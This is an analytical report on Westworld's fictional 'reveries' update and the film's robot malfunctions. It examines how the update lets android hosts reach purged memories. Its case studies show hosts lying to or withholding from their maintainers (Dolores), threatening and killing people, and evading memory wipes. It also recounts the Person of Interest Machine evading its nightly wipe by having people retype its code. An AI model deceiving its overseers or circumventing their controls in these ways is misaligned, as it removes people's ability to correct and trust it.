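# The reveries update in Westworld: a story about an AI change with unplanned effects

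## What is Westworld, and what does an update mean there?

The reveries are a fictional software feature in *Westworld*, a science fiction series that Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created for HBO. The first season's ten episodes ran from October 2 to December 4, 2016. In that season, the founder of a theme park adds small gestures to the software of the park's androids to make them more lifelike. The gestures draw on memories that the staff purge every day. Some of the androids then begin to remember, leave their scripts and deceive the people who maintain them.

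The rest of this report reveals the season's ending, because it is relevant to almost everything about the update. In the last episode, the founder, Robert Ford, tells two of the androids that he has spent decades preparing them to fight back. One of them, Dolores, then shoots him dead at a party and starts firing on the guests.

### The park and its rules

The main story takes place in the 2050s. A company called Delos runs a park that imitates the American frontier, with a town named Sweetwater near its centre. Human visitors, called guests, pay to spend time among androids, called hosts, who look, talk and bleed like people. Many guests come to shoot the hosts or have sex with them. In NPR's *'Westworld' Creators Explore The 'Dark Thrills' Of The Digital Age*, Nolan compared the park to open-world video games such as *Grand Theft Auto*, in which players roam a large map and treat its inhabitants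 more or less as they please.

Each host repeats a daily script, called its loop, unless a guest interrupts. Westworld Wiki's *The Original*, a fan-written account of the first episode, describes one such loop. Dolores Abernathy, a rancher's daughter, wakes up, talks to her father on the porch, rides into town and drops a can of condensed milk beside her horse. One day Teddy, a gunfighter and also a host, picks up the can and rides home with her. The next day a returning guest intercepts Teddy, so another guest, the Man in Black, hands her the can, and she spends the afternoon painting by the river.

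The Man in Black has been coming to Westworld for thirty years, but Dolores greets him as a stranger because technicians wipe hosts, purging their memories at the end of a loop. The purge removes the memories from use but does not overwrite them, and the reveries draw on the memories that remain. There is also a safeguard in case somebody forgets to wipe a host. According to Westworld Wiki, the host will take the leftover memories for dreams.

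Hosts also must not harm guests, and several mechanisms enforce this. The park's guns fire real bullets at hosts but shoot at low velocity when aimed at a guest, so a hit stings like a paintball. Some hosts lack permission to use a weapon at all, and every host has a reflex to step in when a human is in danger. Hosts in the rougher districts far from Sweetwater can still beat a guest, but they cannot kill one until the finale.

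### Who does what

| Name | Role |
|---|---|
| Robert Ford | Co-founder and director of the park; author of the reveries |
| Arnold Weber | Co-founder, dead for some 35 years |
| Bernard Lowe | Head of Behavior, the division that programs the hosts; secretly a host himself, modelled on Arnold |
| Elsie Hughes | Programmer in Behavior, under Bernard |
| Theresa Cullen | Head of Quality Assurance (QA) |
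| Ashley Stubbs | Head of security, within QA |
| Lee Sizemore | Head of Narrative, the division that writes the storylines |
| Charlotte Hale | Executive director of the Delos board |
| Dolores Abernathy | Host; rancher's daughter, and the oldest host still working |
| Maeve Millay | Host; madam of the Sweetwater saloon |
| Peter Abernathy | Host; Dolores's father |
| Clementine Pennyfeather | Host; sex worker in Maeve's saloon |

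QA, which HBO's *Theresa Cullen* defines as "the department in charge of park standards and safety", monitors the park and sends in armed teams when a host misbehaves. In a software company, quality assurance means testing a product before and after release. At the park, Behavior does most of that testing. It also handles programming, diagnostics and software repairs, according to Westworld Wiki's *Westworld Mesa Hub divisions*, so the division that writes the hosts' code also tests it. Theresa can order hosts out of service, but she depends on Bernard's people to tell her what is wrong with them.

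She also seems to carry messages between the board and Ford, according to Business Insider's *A quick guide to every major character in 'Westworld'*. Sizemore has his own reason to care about software faults, because every host that QA pulls out of the park leaves one of his stories missing a character. Ford outranks all of them, and only he can veto a storyline.

### Builds, updates and rollbacks

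In ordinary software, a build is a version of a program, assembled and ready to run. An update changes the version on machines already in use. A rollback returns those machines to the version they ran before.

The park's staff use the words in much the same way, except that a host's build includes a character as well as code. Peter Abernathy has been a rancher for ten years. Before that he was a sheriff, and before that the Professor, the leader of a desert cult in a horror storyline, who liked to quote Shakespeare, John Donne and Gertrude Stein. Those earlier roles are his prior builds. A role can also move to a different body. When the staff retire Peter at the end of the first episode, the host who used to tend bar in the saloon takes his chair on the porch and speaks his lines, and Dolores answers him exactly as she answered Peter.

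When things first go wrong, the update has reached about 10% of the hosts, or roughly 200 machines, in a park with 1,400 guests. Engineers use the term "staged rollout" for releasing an update to a small share of machines first to catch faults. The reveries are one part of the update, which Ford added himself, but characters and viewers tend to use "the update" for both the reveries and the whole release.

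The first visible fault occurs when a host playing a sheriff seizes up on the trail in front of two guests, repeating himself as if he had suffered a stroke. Theresa proposes to recall the updated hosts and roll them back, which is a standard response to a bad release. A rollback restores the old program but does not necessarily undo what the machine has done or stored since the update.

A scene in the first episode resembles a rollback. Peter has found a guest's photograph of a modern city, stared at it all night and stopped following his script. Ford questions him in the laboratory and asks him to access his "previous configuration". Peter at once gives his name and says his purposes are to tend the herd, look after his wife and protect Dolores. Then he breaks off, frightened, and says he has to warn Dolores about the things people do to her. Nobody explains what a previous configuration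 covers, so this may not be a rollback in the engineer's sense. Still, Westworld Wiki describes Peter's normal self returning on command and his distress returning a few lines later.

### Capability and behaviour

An update can change a system's capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, or its behaviour, used here in the narrower sense of what it tends to do. The two are easy to confuse. A host that becomes able to recall yesterday has gained a capability. If a host starts swearing more than it did last week, its behaviour has changed, but it was always able to swear.

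The hosts' own control panel mixes the two. Technicians adjust a host's personality on a tablet with a chart of twenty attributes, most or all of them on a scale from 1 to 20. In the definitions that Westworld Wiki gives, twelve of the twenty are a "propensity" to do something, such as aggression, loyalty or candor. Seven are an "ability", such as coordination or imagination. The remaining one, bulk apperception, is overall intelligence. When staff turn up Maeve's aggression early in the season because she is doing poorly with guests, they change her behaviour. When she later gets two technicians to raise her bulk apperception to the maximum, she gains capability. (Neither change comes from the update. People make both by hand.)

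The line between a new capability and a new behaviour blurs in practice, because a new capability usually changes behaviour sooner or later. A host who remembers who shot her yesterday has a reason to act differently today. But her behaviour may not change for a while, and until it does, the new capability is harder to notice than a new behaviour would be. Anyone in the saloon can hear a host swearing, but a host who remembers yesterday and keeps quiet about it looks the same as one who remembers nothing.

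### The 1973 film

Nolan and Joy adapted the series from the 1973 film of the same name, which Michael Crichton wrote and directed. The film is set in Delos, a resort with three areas modelled on the Old West, medieval Europe and ancient Rome, where guests pay $1,000 a day to live among robots. The robots malfunction and kill people. The most famous is the Gunslinger, which is supposed to lose gunfights but wins one.

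The film offers something like an explanation in a meeting of the resort's supervisors, transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *Westworld (1973)*. One supervisor reports that since opening day, the robots had broken down at the rate computers predicted, 0.3 malfunctions per 24-hour period. Then, six weeks before the meeting, the rate in Roman World began to rise, and it doubled within a week. An unusual share of the faults were in the robots' central systems rather than their outer parts. The staff found and fixed a problem with humidity control, but the rate kept climbing. The same problem then spread to Medieval World and later to Western World. The supervisor compares the pattern to an infectious disease. A colleague finds it hard to believe in "a disease of machinery". The supervisor answers that other computers designed some of these machines and adds, "We don't know exactly how they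 work."

After a robot rattlesnake bites a guest, technicians find that its logic circuits failed to respond, but they find no damage, no tampering "and no clue to the malfunction". Somebody suggests "central mechanism psychosis", which names the fault without explaining it. KQED (2018) remarked that, at least to a modern ear, the supervisors are quite obviously describing a computer virus. The fault's spread from area to area fits that reading, though nobody in the control room finds a program passing from one robot to another.

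Critics have not settled the cause of the malfunction either. Bigliardi (2019), in *We Don't Know Exactly How They Work*, reviewed what scholars had written about the film. Jimena Escudero Pérez observed that the robots may suffer from a simple anomaly, or other robots may have reprogrammed them on purpose. Kevin LaGrandeur blamed owners who put the machines to work without thorough checks or adequate failsafes. That explains the deaths better than it explains the malfunction. The supervisors cut the power to stop the robots, but the control room doors are electric, so the supervisors suffocate inside while the robots carry on for up to twelve hours on stored charge.

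A more definite motive circulated when the film came out. In the synopsis in *Behind the Scenes on Westworld* (Lightman, 1973), the Gunslinger responds to the pleasure that guests take in killing it, until it feels an urge to shoot back. This would make the film a story about a machine waking up, which is much closer to the series. But no dialogue in the film supports this motive, and it reads more like publicity than a finding by anyone at Delos.

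Crichton's technicians do modify their robots. They program a queen to be unfaithful and give the Black Knight a weak left side so that a guest can beat him. While repairing the Gunslinger, they also give it sharper hearing and new infrared vision, which it later uses to hunt the last surviving hero. The upgrade makes a machine that is about to fail more capable, but it can't have started the breakdowns, which had already been spreading for weeks. Nobody in the film traces the failures to any change that a person made.

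Crichton later said that the film was as much about deciding whether to close the resort as about a robot running amok. One supervisor wants to shut it down for a month. The others settle for admitting no new guests, and they hear that the directors fear for tourist confidence.

The series keeps that argument about closing but removes the mystery behind it. Bernard and Theresa know that a release went out and how many hosts received it. They have an older version to return to, and they can find out who wrote the suspect code. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Westworld* identifies Ford as the great difference between the two versions. The film had no such figure, and its corporate builders come across as more incompetent than hubristic. With Ford in the story, the trouble can be traced to a person and a date. Crichton's disease survives in one place, the second episode, where Bernard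 and Theresa debate whether a host's anomaly is contagious, according to the synopsis in Microsoft's *The Original*.

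## How do the reveries work?

Most of what viewers learn about the mechanism comes from a short conversation in the first episode. In a laboratory, Bernard asks Elsie whether she notices anything different about Clementine's gestures, and she picks out a nonstandard finger movement. Bernard explains that Ford has slipped a new class of gestures into the update and calls them reveries. Unlike the old, generic gestures, each reverie refers to a specific memory.

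Elsie points out that the staff purge those memories at the end of every loop. Bernard replies that the memories remain until something overwrites them, and that Ford has found a way to reach them, "like a subconscious".

### Purging without overwriting

Ordinary computers often delete files in a similar way. A disk keeps an index of what it holds and where. Deleting a file typically removes its entry from the index and marks the space as free, but the contents stay until the computer overwrites them. Programs that look files up in the index no longer find it, but recovery software can read the disk directly.

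The purge seems to stop hosts from finding their memories without erasing the records, although Bernard never explains it in detail. Dolores cannot find her memory of yesterday, so as far as she knows, there was no yesterday.

In Bernard's account, the memories the reveries draw on have been purged but not yet overwritten. Recaps of the show tend to miss this distinction. Murderboarding, a blog, describes the reveries as drawing on memories that "haven't been purged yet". Cinema St. Louis, writing about the second season, says Dolores recalls memories that have presumably been "deleted and overwritten hundreds of times", in which case there should be nothing left to recall.

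The reveries therefore don't have to break the wipe. Technicians can keep wiping hosts as before, and the procedure can finish without an error, because Ford's code bypasses it. If the comparison with a disk holds, wiping a host a second time would not help, because it would hide the memory again but leave it where the next reverie could access it.

### From a memory to a gesture

In a review of the episode, Kathryn Trammell describes Clementine's new gesture as a fingertip touching the edge of her mouth, as if she were remembering a kiss. Nobody says which memory the gesture comes from. A kiss is a reasonable guess because Clementine is a host who works in a saloon brothel, but the gesture would have much the same effect if the memory were of something else.

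Generic gestures come from a common stock, so a guest who spends long enough in the saloon might see two hosts rub their chins in the same way for no reason. Clementine's gesture has a reason, even if neither she nor the guest knows what it is, so she looks like somebody who has just thought of something. Bernard says that tiny details like this make the hosts seem real and make guests fall in love with them. Elsie has just heard how the gesture works, but it still affects her, and she kisses Clementine when Bernard leaves the room.

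In a less charming example, Teddy wakes up on the train at the end of the episode and absently rubs the spot where a bullet killed him the day before. The blogger Wyrd Smythe points out that the Man in Black had also shot Teddy earlier in the episode, and that Teddy seemed fine the next morning. Something appears to have changed between the two mornings, but the episode never establishes whether or when Teddy received the update.

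If Teddy's gesture is a reverie, Ford's code can draw on unpleasant memories as well as pleasant ones. Bernard doesn't mention any filter, and one that allowed only pleasant memories would have left few to use, because guests treat the hosts so badly.

### The step that Bernard leaves out

A subconscious usually means something that influences what a person does without the person being aware of it. In Clementine's case, the memory would move her finger and she would learn nothing from it. Bernard seems to assume that the influence runs in only one direction, but he doesn't describe any part of the software that would keep it that way.

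To tie a gesture to a specific memory, some part of the host has to find that memory and read at least a little of it. No part of a working host did this before the update. The update links the host's running program to the stored scene in order to shape a movement, but the link may also expose the memory's content to the rest of the host's mind, depending on how carefully Ford closed it off.

As Bernard describes it, the code gives the hosts access to the memories themselves. Ford could have got similar gestures without that link. A technician could have copied a few movements from Clementine's old records and loaded them as new gestures. She would then touch her lip in the same way, but the gesture wouldn't be connected to her memory of the kiss. This would have been much safer, though it would have taken more work and the gestures would have gone stale as the hosts had new experiences.

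By the end of the episode, Bernard has a reason to doubt his own comparison. Peter Abernathy starts quoting from a role he played years earlier, and Bernard concludes that the reveries are letting Abernathy reach fragments of prior builds. In the seventh episode, Bernard tells Theresa that the ability to deviate from programmed behaviour "arises out of the hosts' recall of past iterations", as quoted in the Julian Jaynes Society's *Westworld & The Bicameral Mind* (2016), a series of commentaries on the season. His explanation to Elsie had covered gestures but not this role of recall.

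Favard's article *The maze wasn't made for you*, in the journal *TV/Series*, describes the update in the opposite order from Bernard. It says the reveries let the hosts slowly access their memories, including those of their previous roles, and that this triggers the subtle gestures. On this account, the gestures are a visible by-product of the access to memory. This reading fits the rest of the season better than Bernard's first explanation does.

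### From a gesture to a comparison

The route from a finger movement to a host who understands her situation could have four stages:

1. A memory shapes a gesture, and the host is unaware of it.
2. A fragment of the memory reaches the host's awareness.
3. The host relives a whole scene.
4. The host compares one loop with another and notices that they repeat.

Each stage appears somewhere in the season, but no host clearly goes through all four in order. The idea that one stage causes the next is mostly inference.

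The move from gesture to fragment is the least certain step. Clementine makes the gesture, but the season never shows one of her memories afterward. Maeve has many fragments, but they begin after Dolores stops her in the street and repeats a line from *Romeo and Juliet* that Peter had whispered to her. Favard compares this to the activation of sleeper agents in *Battlestar Galactica*, an earlier series about androids. If the line triggered Maeve's fragments, the reveries may only have made her memories available.

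Teddy comes closest to showing the full progression from gesture to memory. He touches his wound in the first episode, and by the eighth he is having real memories, as /Film's *'Westworld' Spoiler Review* notes. However, Ford gives him a new backstory in the third episode, which is at least one other possible cause of the memories.

The third stage is better supported. The eighth episode takes its title, "Trace Decay", from a theory in psychology. As /Film explains it, the theory holds that a new memory starts to fade within about thirty seconds unless a person rehearses it. Hosts, however, forget only because somebody has programmed them to, and a memory that nobody has revisited for years can return with perfect clarity. Gameranx's recap also says that hosts relive entire memories in perfect detail. In an earlier build, Maeve lived on the frontier with a young daughter. She relives the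 scene in which the Man in Black stabbed her and shot the girl.

Because hosts have perfect recall, they can mistake memories for the present. People can often tell the two apart partly because memories are fainter, a clue that hosts lack. In Primetimer's *Westworld creators explain the Season 2 premiere twist*, Nolan says that throughout the first season Dolores is remembering things and mistaking them for reality. Some of her scenes take place about thirty years before others, and the show doesn't confirm this until late in the season. So a host can relive a scene without learning anything about her past, because she doesn't know the scene is in the past.

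The fourth stage therefore requires the host to put the scenes in order as well as recall them clearly. The Julian Jaynes Society connects this to the work of Julian Jaynes, a psychologist who argued that humans learned to be conscious rather than being born conscious. Jaynes considered the ability to see one's life on a timeline a key element of consciousness, and the Society reads the reveries as the start of this kind of memory in the hosts. It also found the word "reveries" in the first paragraph of Jaynes's best-known book. The Society has a good case, despite its possible bias towards finding Jaynes's influence, since the finale, "The Bicameral Mind", is named after his theory.

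The clearest example of a comparison comes in the fourth episode, when Maeve draws a figure in a protective suit that she has glimpsed in a flash of memory. When she lifts a floorboard to hide the drawing, she finds several others like it that she doesn't remember making. She realizes from the drawings that this has happened before, which she hadn't known from memory alone.

The park's staff seem to know to watch for hosts making comparisons. In the interview that opens the first episode, an unseen interviewer asks Dolores whether she ever feels inconsistencies or repetition in her world. She answers that all lives have routine and hers is no different, and the interviewer moves on to the last question.

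### Why a small change to memory matters

The reveries would probably appear near blinking and posture in release notes, but they get around the memory wipe, which does more than keep the stories tidy. Murderboarding points out that, given what guests do to the hosts, nobody wants to deal with a host who is traumatised or holding a grudge.

A host cannot hold a grudge without remembering the injury and who caused it. She also cannot notice that her days repeat if she remembers only one of them. Planning is hard too, because if Dolores decided one evening to leave the ranch for good, a wipe would erase the decision and she would have to reach it again from nothing. The rules about weapons and harming guests limit what a host can do on a given day, but no safeguard other than the wipe obviously limits what she can learn or plan over many days.

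Favard compares the hosts with the Machine in *Person of Interest*, Nolan's earlier series about an artificial superintelligence that predicts crimes. Its designer, Harold Finch, makes it delete its memories every midnight so that it will not become a person. The Machine gets around this by inventing a false identity, acquiring a company and employing people to copy its code onto paper and type it back in the next day. Like Maeve's drawings under the floorboard, the paper copies keep memories where the wipe does not reach.

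The reveries start as small gestures, such as a finger movement that makes guests fall in love, but by the finale memory has a much larger role. Maeve wants to be rid of the memory of her daughter. Bernard tells her he cannot remove it without destroying her, and asks how she could learn from her mistakes if she didn't remember them.

### Memory, improvisation and self-interest

In flashbacks, Arnold describes to Dolores a series of steps towards consciousness. Memory comes first, then improvisation, then self-interest, and finally something at the "center of the maze" that Arnold cannot program. Favard organises much of the article around these steps and treats memory as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. To explain what memory contributes, Favard uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is having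 information available for use, including information about oneself. Phenomenal consciousness is what it feels like to have an experience. The reveries clearly give the hosts more access consciousness, but this doesn't show that they also give the hosts phenomenal consciousness. Ford and Arnold disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness exists at all.

The hosts could already improvise a little before the update, because guests interrupt their scripts all the time. Bernard links this ability to memory when he tells Theresa that variation comes out of repetition. A plausible explanation is that a host who remembers how a scene went last time can try something different, instead of depending on a guest or on chance to change the scene.

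Favard is cautious about how much this proves. When a technician shows Maeve a tablet that displays her words as she speaks them, she freezes. Later she learns that her escape, which looks like large-scale improvisation, is also listed step by step in her code. Favard thinks Maeve first acts freely at the end of the season, when she gets off the train leaving the park and goes back for her daughter. This doesn't quite fit with self-interest as the third step, because she gives up her own escape for a child from an old storyline, but it shows how much a memory can influence a host's decisions.

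Other critics link memory to revolt more directly. Clavin and La Casse argue in *Triggered* that remembered trauma awakens the hosts politically and frees them from the clichéd gender roles the park wrote for them. The Christian Century's *Robots of the West* sums up the show's claim as memory leading to consciousness, and consciousness to violence. Dolores fits that summary well, but Maeve fits it only in part. She kills people on her way out, but the memory that matters most to her makes her turn back.

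### What the show leaves unexplained

Viewers never learn in the first season where in a host the memories are. The second season gives more detail about the mind as a whole. In one episode, as Rappler recounts, a machine removes a red ball from Bernard's head, apparently the container of a host's consciousness, and plugs it into the Cradle, a system that holds back-ups. The scene doesn't settle whether the purged memories are in the ball, the back-ups or both. Anyone trying to destroy them would need to know, because erasing a memory from the host would achieve little if a copy survived elsewhere.

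Stubbs says technicians have repaired Dolores so many times that she is practically brand new, yet she recalls events from more than thirty years ago. Either nobody ever replaced the part that holds her memories, or somebody copied its contents to the new part each time.

No one explains why the wipes don't overwrite old memories, either. If the hosts reused their storage as an ordinary computer does, some of Dolores's oldest memories should have disappeared long ago. Perhaps the storage is so large that it never fills up. Purging might also be quicker than overwriting, which would help a park that has to return hosts to their loops by morning. Or the staff may want to keep old roles available, as Ford's request for Peter's previous configuration suggests. These are all guesses, and none of them requires the technicians to have made a mistake.

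The oddest thing left unexplained is why some hosts seem unaffected. When the staff examine the updated hosts at the end of the first episode, Bernard reports that most are checking out fine. These hosts had received the same update as Peter, and many presumably had memories just as bad. Nobody works out whether the reveries really had no effect on them or, if so, why.

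## Which changes in the hosts did the update cause?

Most of the updated hosts pass their examination, so the evidence against the update comes from the few that fail. Sheriff Pickett, a bandit named Walter, and Peter Abernathy fail in the first episode. Dolores and Maeve change far more over the season, but nobody says whether either of them received the update.

The staff have good reason to suspect the update. About a tenth of the hosts had received it, so if three faults occurred in hosts at random, the chance that all three would be in updated hosts is about one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that Pickett, Walter and Peter all had the update, as the staff seem to believe, and that people were watching the other hosts just as closely. It also doesn't explain how the update caused the faults.

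### Sheriff Pickett's seizure

Sheriff Pickett starts repeating himself on the trail just after a fly lands on his cheek. In the laboratory, Bernard tells Theresa that he hasn't finished his diagnostics and can't rule out the update as the cause. He adds that Pickett's core code is intact, so Pickett can't hurt even a fly.

Wyrd Smythe wonders whether the fly caused Pickett's failure. Pickett seems to be trying to look at it with his left eye, and perhaps he wants to swat it but isn't allowed to. This is only a guess, and Teddy lets a fly walk across his eye later in the episode without trouble, but it would explain why Pickett failed when he did.

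Nothing Pickett does suggests he is remembering anything. Repetition was also a problem in early hosts, as Ford mentions while drinking with Old Bill, the second host ever built, who keeps repeating the same toast. So the main evidence linking the seizure to the reveries is its timing.

### Walter's killings and the milk

Walter and his partner Rebus are the bandits who attack the Abernathy ranch. They are supposed to turn on each other only if a guest takes them on a storyline called High Sierra, and Elsie says that Walter always dies in it. Instead, Walter kills Rebus, shoots up a saloon and pours milk over the bodies. He announces that he isn't going to die this time, addressing somebody called Arnold. He tells two guests cowering on the floor that the milk isn't for them, but he doesn't hurt them.

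The milk in the saloon scene comes from Walter's normal routine. At the ranch, Rebus pours milk over Peter's corpse and hands Walter the bottle. In the saloon, Walter does what he has watched Rebus do, even though it doesn't belong there.

Bernard takes the killings as confirmation that the update is at fault. Elsie finds better evidence in the third episode, when she goes through the footage and the logs. All six hosts Walter shot had killed him in earlier storylines, as AceShowbiz's *Westworld Episode 1.03 The Stray* recounts. There were nine hosts in the saloon, according to Refinery29 (2016), so he spared three. If those three had never killed him, a gunman choosing six victims at random would have a 1 in 84 chance of picking exactly the six who had. Elsie doesn't mention whether the other three had killed him, though, so the chance of a coincidence could be higher.

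Walter is a bandit who already shot other hosts most nights, but he now seems to know who has shot him. He could hardly know this without memories that the staff had purged, so he is one of the two best cases for the reveries having changed a host. The main complication is that Walter may have been hearing from Arnold as well as remembering.

### Peter Abernathy, the photograph and the Professor

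Peter can see the modern city in the photograph, but when he shows it to Dolores, she says it doesn't look like anything to her, which is how hosts respond to things their software hides from them. In the morning, he tells her he had a question he isn't supposed to ask. He quotes a line about devils from *The Tempest*, whispers something in her ear and tells her to leave.

After Peter briefly returns to normal in the laboratory, Ford tells him to go back to his current build and asks his name again. Peter answers with Gertrude Stein's line about a rose. When Ford asks for his itinerary, Peter says he is going to meet his maker. Ford tells him he's in luck and asks what he would like to say. Peter threatens revenge in words from *Henry IV* and *King Lear*, grabs Ford by the arms and tells him he is in a prison of his own sins.

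Bernard says nobody programmed Peter to do any of this. Ford recognises the Shakespeare from Peter's earlier role as the Professor, and Bernard blames the reveries. Ford seems untroubled and calls it their old work coming back to haunt them.

The evidence of recall is strong here because the staff can trace the lines to a particular role that ended more than ten years earlier. Peter also does more than play back a recording, because his threats answer the question Ford has just asked. Some of what he says comes from neither role. When he tells Ford that he must warn Dolores about the things people do to her, he seems to be drawing on many nights at the ranch.

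The photograph is harder to explain. Peter found it in the evening and stared at it until morning, before anyone wiped him, so he didn't need memories from an earlier loop to be upset by it. Elsie can't explain it either. In the second episode, "Chestnut", she has checked every similar breakdown she could find. Those hosts reacted at once, but Peter got all the way home first, as if he were mulling it over. Westworld Wiki's *Chestnut* describes her blaming Ford's addition to the update. Bernard doubts that a photograph could do so much damage and suspects outside interference, according to TVmaze's *Chestnut Recap*. Ford doesn't believe there was any. Perhaps the reveries gave Peter something to compare with the city in the picture, but nobody in the story suggests this, and his software should have hidden the picture from him anyway.

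### Dolores, Stubbs and the fly

Stubbs questions Dolores while Ford is busy with her father. She says her father told her not to repeat what he whispered. When Stubbs promises to keep it to himself, she gives him a line from *Romeo and Juliet*: "These violent delights have violent ends." A flash of memory shows Peter still whispering after that line, so she has apparently left something out. When Stubbs asks, she says that she has never lied to the staff and that of course she would never hurt a living thing. The programmer beside him worries that the episode with Peter has affected her core code, but Stubbs sends her back to the ranch, where she swats a fly on her neck and kills it.

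These are usually taken as two lies, but the second is less clear. Dolores kills the fly after the interview, and when she gave her answer she may have believed it. The swat does break a pattern, because earlier in the episode a fly walked over her open eye and she didn't blink. It doesn't obviously involve memory, though. (Swatting a fly is also the kind of small, lifelike movement that Ford wanted, even if he presumably had gentler ones in mind.)

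Dolores's omission of part of the whisper looks more deliberate, but she already had practice at keeping secrets. About thirty-five years earlier, Arnold used to meet her in private, tell her not to mention their talks and have her delete them from her logs. When he asks in one session whether she has told anyone, she replies that he told her not to. Castleton (2016) points out in *'Westworld' Grapples with the 'Voice of God'* that this isn't the same as saying no.

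It isn't certain that Dolores had the update. In the first episode, the staff stage a shoot-out as cover for bringing in the updated hosts. Elsie finds Dolores crying over Teddy's body, puts her to sleep and reports that they've got them all. This suggests that Dolores and Teddy were both among the updated hosts, though the staff would have had to collect Teddy anyway because he was dead.

Dolores's memories affect what she does in the third episode. Teddy tries to teach her to shoot, but she can't pull the trigger. That evening, Rebus drags her into the barn. She sees a memory of the Man in Black standing over her there, hears a voice telling her to kill him, and shoots Rebus. Outside, another bandit shoots her in the stomach. The scene then jumps back a few seconds to when she is unhurt, and she rides off before he can hit her.

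Castleton takes this to mean that the host now knows what is about to happen. Smythe is less sure and wonders whether the host hallucinated or imagined the wound. If she was remembering an earlier death, this is the season's clearest case of a host using recall to avoid a mistake, and a fairly simple form of planning about five seconds ahead.

In the next scene, Dolores stumbles into the camp of a guest named William and collapses. This happened some thirty years before her escape from the ranch, though it looks as if she has just escaped. Smythe notices that she left the ranch on a horse but arrives at the camp on foot. Her actions on the journey with William therefore can't be an effect of the reveries.

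### Maeve wakes during repair

In "Chestnut", Dolores stops in the street, sees it full of bodies, and repeats Peter's line from *Romeo and Juliet* to Maeve. Soon afterwards, Maeve is giving a guest her usual speech when she remembers an attack on her old home, and she loses the guest. The staff, who see only that her numbers are falling, double her aggression, which frightens the next guest away too. They are ready to retire her when Elsie undoes the damage and, according to TVmaze, raises Maeve's emotional acuity. Maeve does well back at the saloon, then watches a guest shoot Teddy.

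That night she dreams of her daughter and the Man in Black. She counts backwards from three, her trick for escaping nightmares, and wakes up on an operating table, where two technicians, Felix and Sylvester, are treating an infection in her abdomen. She threatens them with a scalpel and runs, holding her abdomen with one hand, until she finds a room full of dead hosts, including Teddy. The technicians sedate her and tell nobody.

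The two technicians each blame the other for not putting Maeve into sleep mode properly. If one of them did make that mistake, she woke because of it, and any host might have done the same. The countdown may also have mattered, because Maeve counts down to wake herself from nightmares, much as Elsie counts down from three to wake her after working on her. The two countdowns appear close together in Smythe's notes, but the episode doesn't show whether the numbers work as a command.

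By the time Maeve wakes, she has heard Dolores's line, and two sets of programmers have changed her personality. She may also have had the reveries, which would help explain her flashbacks. But it is hard to say how much the reveries contributed to her escape from the table.

### The phrase, the voice and the woodcutter

Arnold used the line from *Romeo and Juliet* long before the update. In the finale's flashbacks, he says it just before Dolores shoots him, as he instructed. Hosts do respond to set phrases, since the staff can put one to sleep by saying "a deep and dreamless slumber". Peter's line could be a similar command, or it could disturb hosts who have reason to be disturbed. Either way, it doesn't seem to explain Pickett or Walter, because nobody says it to them on screen.

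The voice is a separate influence. It wakes Dolores at night and asks if she remembers, and she goes outside and digs up a gun. In the third episode, Bernard tells Ford that the malfunctioning hosts were all talking to Arnold. Ford explains that Arnold once tried to make the hosts conscious by having them hear their programming as an inner voice. He says the project was abandoned and only the voice commands are left.

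In the sixth episode, Elsie discovers that someone inside the company is broadcasting to the hosts, and Criminal Element's recap gives this as the reason they hear voices. So a host who hears Arnold may be remembering him, following new instructions from someone else, or both. This weakens the case that the reveries caused Walter's killings, though whoever was broadcasting would have needed to know a lot about Walter's past to pick those six hosts as victims.

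Before viewers knew any of this, /Film suggested that Bernard might have started the trouble unintentionally. At that point he appeared to be the man in the secret sessions with Dolores. That man turned out to be Arnold, on whom Ford modelled Bernard, and the sessions had taken place more than thirty years earlier than /Film supposed. But someone had indeed been working on Dolores before Ford added the reveries.

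Maeve's later abilities also have a more direct cause than the reveries. In the sixth episode, she gets Felix and Sylvester to show her the settings for her mind. She has them lower her loyalty and her sensitivity to pain, and Felix raises her intelligence from 14 to the maximum of 20, which explains how clever she is from then on better than the reveries do. They also find that somebody with more authority than they have had already changed her settings.

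The most misleading case is the woodcutter in the third episode. He wanders away from his camp, and the other hosts are left sitting around an unlit fire because only he has permission to touch an axe. In his tent, Elsie finds carvings marked with a star pattern that Stubbs recognises as Orion. They track him to a ravine, where Elsie puts him into sleep mode so that Stubbs can saw off his head for analysis. Halfway through, the woodcutter wakes up, throws Stubbs aside and climbs out on Stubbs's rope. He lifts a boulder over Elsie, then smashes his own head with it.

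The stray woodcutter looks more like a conscious machine than Pickett does. He leaves his loop, makes art, wakes from sleep mode and seems to choose death over capture. But Elsie later finds a transmitter in his arm, which somebody had been using to smuggle data out of the park by satellite. The satellite's position would have been in Orion, which accounts for his carvings of the constellation. The destruction of his head can be explained without the reveries too. Smythe suspects that he did it to keep anyone from examining his programming, while Castleton also considers a safeguard that stopped him from hurting Elsie.

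The table compares the six cases.

| Host | What happened | What the staff concluded | Link to the reveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickett | Froze and repeated himself | Possibly the update | Weak; mostly timing |
| Walter | Killed six hosts who had killed him | The update | Strong for recall, but he may also have heard a voice |
| Peter | Fixated on a photograph; spoke as the Professor | The reveries | Strong for the old role, weak for the photograph |
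| Dolores | Kept a secret, killed a fly, shot Rebus | Nothing wrong, after the first interview | Plausible for her memories, weak for the secret and the fly |
| Maeve | Relived an old build; woke during repair | Badly chosen settings; the technicians hid the waking | Plausible for the memories, weak for the waking |
| Woodcutter | Left his camp; destroyed his own head | Data smuggling | None |

### Does the fault spread from host to host?

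In "Chestnut", Elsie thinks Peter might be contagious and asks Bernard to bring in every host who had contact with him, including Dolores. Bernard refuses. He says the staff have already examined and cleared Dolores, and tells Elsie not to invent wild stories. The episode then cuts almost directly to Dolores repeating Peter's line to Maeve.

Many viewers concluded that Elsie was right. The fan blog *Westworld Season 1 Episode 2 Walkthrough and Explanation* says that Dolores passed the flaw to Maeve by whispering the phrase, and compares it to the spreading fault in the 1973 film. The flaw could also spread through the hosts' ordinary conversations. Theresa remarks to Bernard that his hosts are always talking to each other, even when no guests are around, and he says they are practising.

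For the fault to spread like a computer virus, Dolores's words would have to copy the reveries into Maeve or change her code in some similar way. If Maeve had already received the update, or could already reach her old memories for some other reason, the words might only have triggered the fault. The staff could have distinguished these cases quite easily by checking whether Maeve was on their list of updated hosts. They could also have said the same words to a host who wasn't on the list and watched what happened.

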